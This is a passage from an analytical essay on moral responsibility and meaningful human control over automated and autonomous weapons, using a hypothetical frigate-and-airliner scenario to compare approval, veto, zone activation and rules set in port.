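Taken literally, this requirement could cover almost every radar tracker and database an armed force uses, and reviewers would have no time left for the dangerous ones. Governments could start with software whose output an officer cannot independently check before the shot. That would cover a program that shows a hostile symbol and a countdown, but not one that sorts satellite pictures for analysts who have a week to study them.

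General AI policies fill some of the gap. NATO's principles for AI in defence, as quoted in The Cove, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They apply to advice as well as to weapons, but the quoted words set no error rate or minimum review time.

The difference in review requirements also gives makers a reason to add an approval button. A missile battery that selects and fires on targets by itself needs two senior reviews unless it qualifies for the exemption. If an operator has to press a button to select each target, the battery counts as semi-autonomous and needs neither review. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires displays that let operators make informed decisions, which should rule out showing only a symbol beside the button. But it sets no minimum time for the operator to look at the display before pressing the button.

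## How moral responsibility changes with the point of human decision

An approval button can exempt a weapon from senior review in the United States, but pressing it doesn't make a person morally responsible for whatever the weapon hits. Blame normally depends on what people knew, intended, could foresee and could still prevent. Moving the last human decision earlier changes all four, though not always for the worse.

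### One aircraft, four decisions

Suppose the frigate's radar detects an aircraft 75 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 250 metres a second. The aircraft has not answered the friend-or-foe challenge, and an airway runs nearby. The captain wants a decision before the aircraft comes within 15 kilometres, so the crew has four minutes. The navy could place the last human decision at any of four points.

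| Last human decision | What the person knows | What the person intends | What the person can foresee | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the shot | This aircraft's height, course and replies, if the screen shows them | To shoot down this aircraft | The likely result of this shot | This shot, by doing nothing |
| Vetoing the shot | The same, if they are looking | To let the system defend the ship | The same, if they are looking | This shot, by acting in time |
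| Switching on a zone | Timetables, weather, threat reports | To shoot down whatever meets the conditions | Roughly how many airliners will pass | Later shots, by narrowing the zone or switching it off |
| Setting the rules in port | Test results and typical traffic | To give many ships a workable rule | Roughly how many mistakes the fleet will make | Nothing on the day, unless they can send a change |

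An officer with a veto may see the same screen as one who approves shots, but doing nothing has the opposite effect. If a fire on board distracts the officer for the four minutes available to decide, the aircraft survives under approval and the ship bears the risk, whereas under a veto the ship fires and the people on the aircraft bear it. Whoever chose the veto also chose who would suffer from the officer's distraction, so they share responsibility for a shot that nobody stopped.

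People who decide earlier know less about the particular aircraft, but they may foresee mistakes better. Suppose the captain switches on automatic fire for three hours, during which nine airliners cross the zone. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of meeting the firing conditions by accident, perhaps because its transponder fails during a descent. The chance of firing on an airliner is then about 0.09%, so the captain can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong.

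The staff who wrote those conditions gave them to 30 ships, and each ship uses them 100 times. Airliners make 27,000 crossings during those uses, and there is a 93% chance that at least one airliner meets the conditions. The staff can't tell which airliner it will be, but if a ship shoots one down, they can hardly call it a freak accident.

### Can anyone fairly answer for the mistake?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks nobody can be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. *Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) starts from the claim that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy demands at least this, and that relatives are entitled to know who killed the person and why. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, run by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers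 three candidates for blame.

The programmers may not be to blame if they warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also do things they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A commander who uses the machine accepts a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire. Sparrow thinks this comparison works if the machine is only unpredictable, but if it really chooses its own targets, the commander would be answering for the machine's decisions. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. If nobody can be held responsible for what the weapon does, using it is wrong.

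For a frigate that fires on written rules, the artillery comparison seems right. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) himself separates automatic systems such as Phalanx from autonomous ones, which leave some uncertainty about what they will attack, and why, even when they work perfectly. A learned classifier would make the frigate more like an autonomous system. Its errors still seem more like the scatter of shells than a soldier's choices, but gunners have tables showing how shells scatter, and a captain may have no comparable data on how often the classifier errs in these waters. Much of the gap in responsibility would then come from a lack of testing, which the navy can improve.

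Responsibility can remain unclear even when a person makes the final decision to fire. In Sparrow's example, AI uses sensor data to generate icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe for fighter pilots. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the resulting shot. The frigate's officer is in the same position if the only information available is a red symbol.

### Taking responsibility and sharing it

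Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules people gave it, so whoever determined what it may attack has decided to kill. In his view, the machine itself decides nothing, and the worry about accountability gaps is significantly overstated.

This is convincing when the frigate shoots down an attacker of the kind the rules were meant for. It is less convincing for the airliner, because the staff in port never decided to kill its passengers, though neither did the captain of the Vincennes. People can be to blame for deaths they never intended if they were careless about the risk, so it makes sense to ask whether the rule-writers were careless.

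Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept this "blank check" responsibility in advance. For example, an admiral could sign for everything a frigate does on automatic. Relatives of the dead would then have someone to hold to account, and the admiral would probably ask harder questions about the system's tests before signing. But accepting blame is different from deserving it. If the supplier hid a fault that no reasonable question would have uncovered, the supplier did wrong even though the admiral accepted responsibility.

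Responsibility for killing in war is already shared, since soldiers kill on behalf of a political community and under orders from commanders who chose the mission. If the frigate shoots down the airliner, the staff may be at fault for a rule that treats silence as hostile, a technician for not reporting broken friend-or-foe equipment, and the captain for leaving the zone active under an airway. Each may be fully to blame for their own mistake, even if that mistake would have been harmless without the others. The captain may also be at fault for running a disorganised ship, even if no subordinate committed a crime.

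*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from January 2025, describes agency in war as increasingly distributed between people and machines. That may be accurate about who or what shapes the outcome, but it doesn't mean that machines bear some of the blame and people bear less. In practice, the danger of sharing responsibility is that everyone blames someone else. A navy can reduce this danger by recording beforehand who answers for the rule, the equipment and the zone.

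### Blame on the nearest officer

Sparrow worries that nobody will be responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, who had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

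The shootdowns give her argument mixed support. The US Navy's public summary on the Gettysburg, which left out the equipment faults, fits it well. The Tornado inquiries fit it less well, because the British one also faulted the software and the American one found that the crew had followed procedure. In that case there was more danger of nobody being held accountable than of the crew becoming scapegoats.

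In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2017), Patrick Hew, a scientist in Australia's defence department, tries to establish when blaming a commander would be unfair. He draws on the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces correct Chinese replies by looking up symbols in a rulebook. In Hew's view, a commander who handles symbols on a screen the same way, firing whenever a red triangle crosses a line, is not acting as a moral agent. Neither is one who understands the symbols but cannot check whether they are true.

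The first condition seems too strict. An officer who follows a drill by rote still knows that the triangle stands for an aircraft with people in it, whereas the man in the room has no idea what his symbols mean. The condition is also hard to apply, as Hew admits, because nobody can observe what a commander is thinking.

The second condition is more useful, since an assessor can check whether the officer has a way to tell if the radar and the friend-or-foe equipment are working. A camera would also help, because it shows the officer the object itself instead of the software's inference about it. Hew, like the law, distinguishes an officer who chose not to check from one who couldn't. If the officer couldn't check, some of the responsibility may belong to the people who designed or authorised the system, but Hew knows of no established procedure for dividing it.

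### Tests for meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that meaningful human control requires two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons. For example, the presence of 200 passengers on an aircraft is a reason not to shoot, so a warship, including its crew, should act differently when the aircraft is an airliner. Second, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and the moral significance of using it. Neither condition requires a person to press a button to fire the weapon.

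A frigate can fail both tests even when an officer approves every shot, if that officer sees only a symbol and has never learned where it comes from. The staff in port might easily pass the second test. Whether the ship passes the first depends on whether their rules use information that distinguishes airliners from attackers, and speed and course alone may not be enough. An assessor can check this by replaying an engagement, changing only the facts that make the aircraft civilian, and seeing whether the ship still fires. The two tests don't specify how reliable the response must be. A system that spares 99 airliners in 100 does respond to the reason for holding fire, but few people would call that good enough.

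Amoroso and Tamburrini give more specific rules in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* By default, they want a person to choose the target, possibly from a list that software suggests. They would allow less control only under internationally agreed exceptions, which depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. A veto may be enough for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, when crews use them against incoming shells and missiles. For targets with people inside, a person must approve each attack, even on the high seas with no civilians around. They also consider learned decision-making a reason for more human control.

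Under these rules, a veto is enough if the unidentified aircraft is a missile, but someone must approve the shot if it has a crew, and the frigate's crew doesn't know which it is. A navy could base the choice on speed and altitude, requiring approval for anything slow enough or high enough to be an airliner. Firing on some attackers would then also require approval, which takes longer, but with four minutes available the frigate usually has time.

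Amoroso and Tamburrini mostly reject leaving a person only the decision to activate the weapon, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the operator clearly still chooses the target. Britain faced this problem with its Brimstone missile, which could search for targets inside an area that the operator had chosen. An early version that worked only this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

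### Should a machine decide to kill a person?

Some critics would object to the frigate's automatic mode even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings quoted by Heller, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force. He wanted a human to make a fresh decision each time. Peter Asaro makes a similar argument. As Amoroso and Tamburrini put it, people attacked by a machine have no chance to appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side.

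*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) separates two parts of this objection: the machine treats a human being as data, and nobody is left to show mercy when the law would allow an attack. Suppose the aircraft is a damaged enemy bomber flying home with no weapons left, on a course that happens to pass the frigate. It may still be a lawful target. An officer could let it go, but if the captain activated a zone three hours earlier, nobody can make that choice unless someone is watching.

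The objection has less force if the aircraft is an airliner that everyone mistakes for a fighter. An officer who approves the shot is thinking about a hostile pilot, so nobody weighs the passengers' lives under any of the four arrangements, and their safety depends on correct identification.

Sparrow bases his own version of the argument on respect. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in holding that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war, and he holds that this relationship is missing when a machine launches the attack. He concedes that the strongest version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool that someone uses to kill, convention largely determines whether using it is disrespectful. He still considers such conventions important enough to justify a ban.

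*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a paper with the same main title, calls the moral line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Heller likewise thinks critics romanticize war by imagining that most killing happens face to face. A gun crew shelling a map square doesn't consider each person in it, so strictly requiring attention to each person would condemn much ordinary artillery. Some people would accept that conclusion, but a navy that relies on long-range weapons cannot consistently raise the dignity objection only against automatic ones.

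### What the people at risk are owed

If software made fewer mistakes than officers, requiring an officer to decide could lead to more deaths. Ronald Arkin, who works on such systems, argues that machines could have better sensors, feel no fear or anger, and take greater risks to be sure of a target (reviewed in Sparrow). Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

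Suppose officers would shoot down four of every 1,000 airliners in situations like this one, and software would shoot down one. Passengers would have good reason to prefer the software, and a navy that kept the officers would owe an explanation to the families of those killed on the three additional aircraft.

Sparrow replies that the proper standard for protecting civilians is perfection, so soldiers who kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot justify it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. But he is writing about deliberate or negligent killing. An honest misidentification after proper checks is neither, so comparing error rates seems fair here. His reply is stronger against the staff in port, who approve the rule knowing that a mistake somewhere in the fleet is likely.

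The argument from accuracy also needs evidence about the particular system. Heller relies on decades of research into human bias, fear and fatigue, which is a good reason not to idealise the officer but is not evidence of how well a given classifier recognises airliners in the Gulf.

Even if the software is better, it doesn't have to be given the power to fire. A rule could require the officer and the software to agree before the frigate shoots. As with two sensors, this would mean fewer wrong shots, provided their errors are independent, but more missed attackers, which would endanger the crew. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute, argues more generally that restraint can itself be ethically problematic when it leads to harm that commanders could have foreseen and avoided.

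### When the target is an object

Many people who oppose autonomous weapons accept automatic defence against missiles, because destroying a missile kills nobody. Heyns's worry about reducing humans to objects does not apply when the target is a missile.

This argument is sound for a missile over empty sea, but it depends on what the system can hit rather than what people designed it to hit. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado and the ship that shot down the Super Hornet both fired at aircraft misidentified as missiles. Boulanin and colleagues note that concerns about attacking people may extend to objects with people inside, including aircraft. The argument for the frigate therefore depends on how many crewed aircraft could match the firing conditions where it is operating. There may be none over an empty ocean, but near an airport, calling the system "anti-missile" does not rule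 them out.

Debris can kill people even when the identification is correct. Wreckage from a missile flying 5 metres above the surface at 300 metres a second comes down after about a second, so most of it lands within roughly 300 metres. Wreckage from an object 5,000 metres up and moving at 250 metres a second takes about 32 seconds to fall and could travel 8 kilometres, ignoring air resistance.

Whether an interception is justified depends partly on who the missile would otherwise have hit. If it is heading for a town, shooting it down usually makes the people underneath safer, even if some wreckage lands on them. If it is heading for a frigate moored beside the town, shooting it down moves part of the danger from the sailors to residents who may gain nothing from it. The captain can determine much of the risk to residents in advance by choosing where to anchor and in which directions the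 system may fire. An officer with a few seconds to approve a shot is unlikely to consider where the wreckage will land.

The case for using AI in a defensive weapon also doesn't justify putting the same software in an offensive one. Suppose a navy trains a classifier to tell attack boats from fishing boats and connects it to a frigate's gun. The gun fires only at boats racing towards the ship, and this behaviour is itself evidence of an attack. If the navy then loads the classifier into a missile that searches a bay, the missile will encounter boats at anchor, boats going home and boats that have never been near the frigate. The missile is more likely than the gun to hit a fishing boat by mistake, because its targets aren't limited to boats that behave like attackers.

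In defence, the captain decides to protect a known ship from a threat that is coming anyway, but in the attack the captain endangers people who might otherwise have been safe. Amoroso and Tamburrini limit their exception to systems with exclusively defensive functions, so it would not cover the missile.

### Is a later decision always better?

Boulanin and colleagues worry that autonomous weapons put distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision and its results. These distances often grow together, but one can be small while another is large. An officer who approves a red symbol ten seconds before launch may understand the danger far less than a captain who studied airline timetables the evening before.

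Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people judge the system before its use. But early decisions can also be careless. Ekelhof finds that the political guidance at the start of NATO's targeting process is often broad and vague, so a rule that staff write in port may be vague too. The staff also can't list every reason for holding fire. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue against autonomous weapons partly on the ground that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that this makes such weapons wrong in principle, but anyone writing firing rules still has to expect cases that the rules don't cover.

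An example with invented figures shows how early and late decisions protect against different mistakes. Out of 1,000 airliners, the system wrongly labels ten as hostile. A rushed officer who sees only the symbol rejects two of the ten labels, while an officer with time and independent information rejects nine. The captain can also forbid firing inside the airway in advance, which normally protects the 95% of airliners that fly there. If a storm closes the airway and all the airliners fly around it, the rule protects none of them.

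| Arrangement | Airliners fired on, normal day | Airliners fired on, storm |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed approval | 8 | 8 |
| Informed approval | 1 | 1 |
| Airway limit, no approval | 0.5 | 10 |
| Airway limit and rushed approval | 0.4 | 8 |
| Airway limit and informed approval | 0.05 | 1 |

On a normal day, the captain's limit protects airliners better than either officer does, and adding the rushed officer makes little difference. In the storm, the limit protects no airliners because they are no longer flying where they were when the captain set it, but the informed officer still catches nine mistakes in ten. An attacker could also exploit the limit by flying down the airway, a risk the table does not include.

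Someone also has to notice that the storm has made the limit useless. The staff in port don't know about the weather, and the officer at the console has four minutes to identify an aircraft. The captain may have had the forecast for hours. If nobody redraws the zone before the airliners turn, the captain bears most of the blame, even if asleep when the ship fires.
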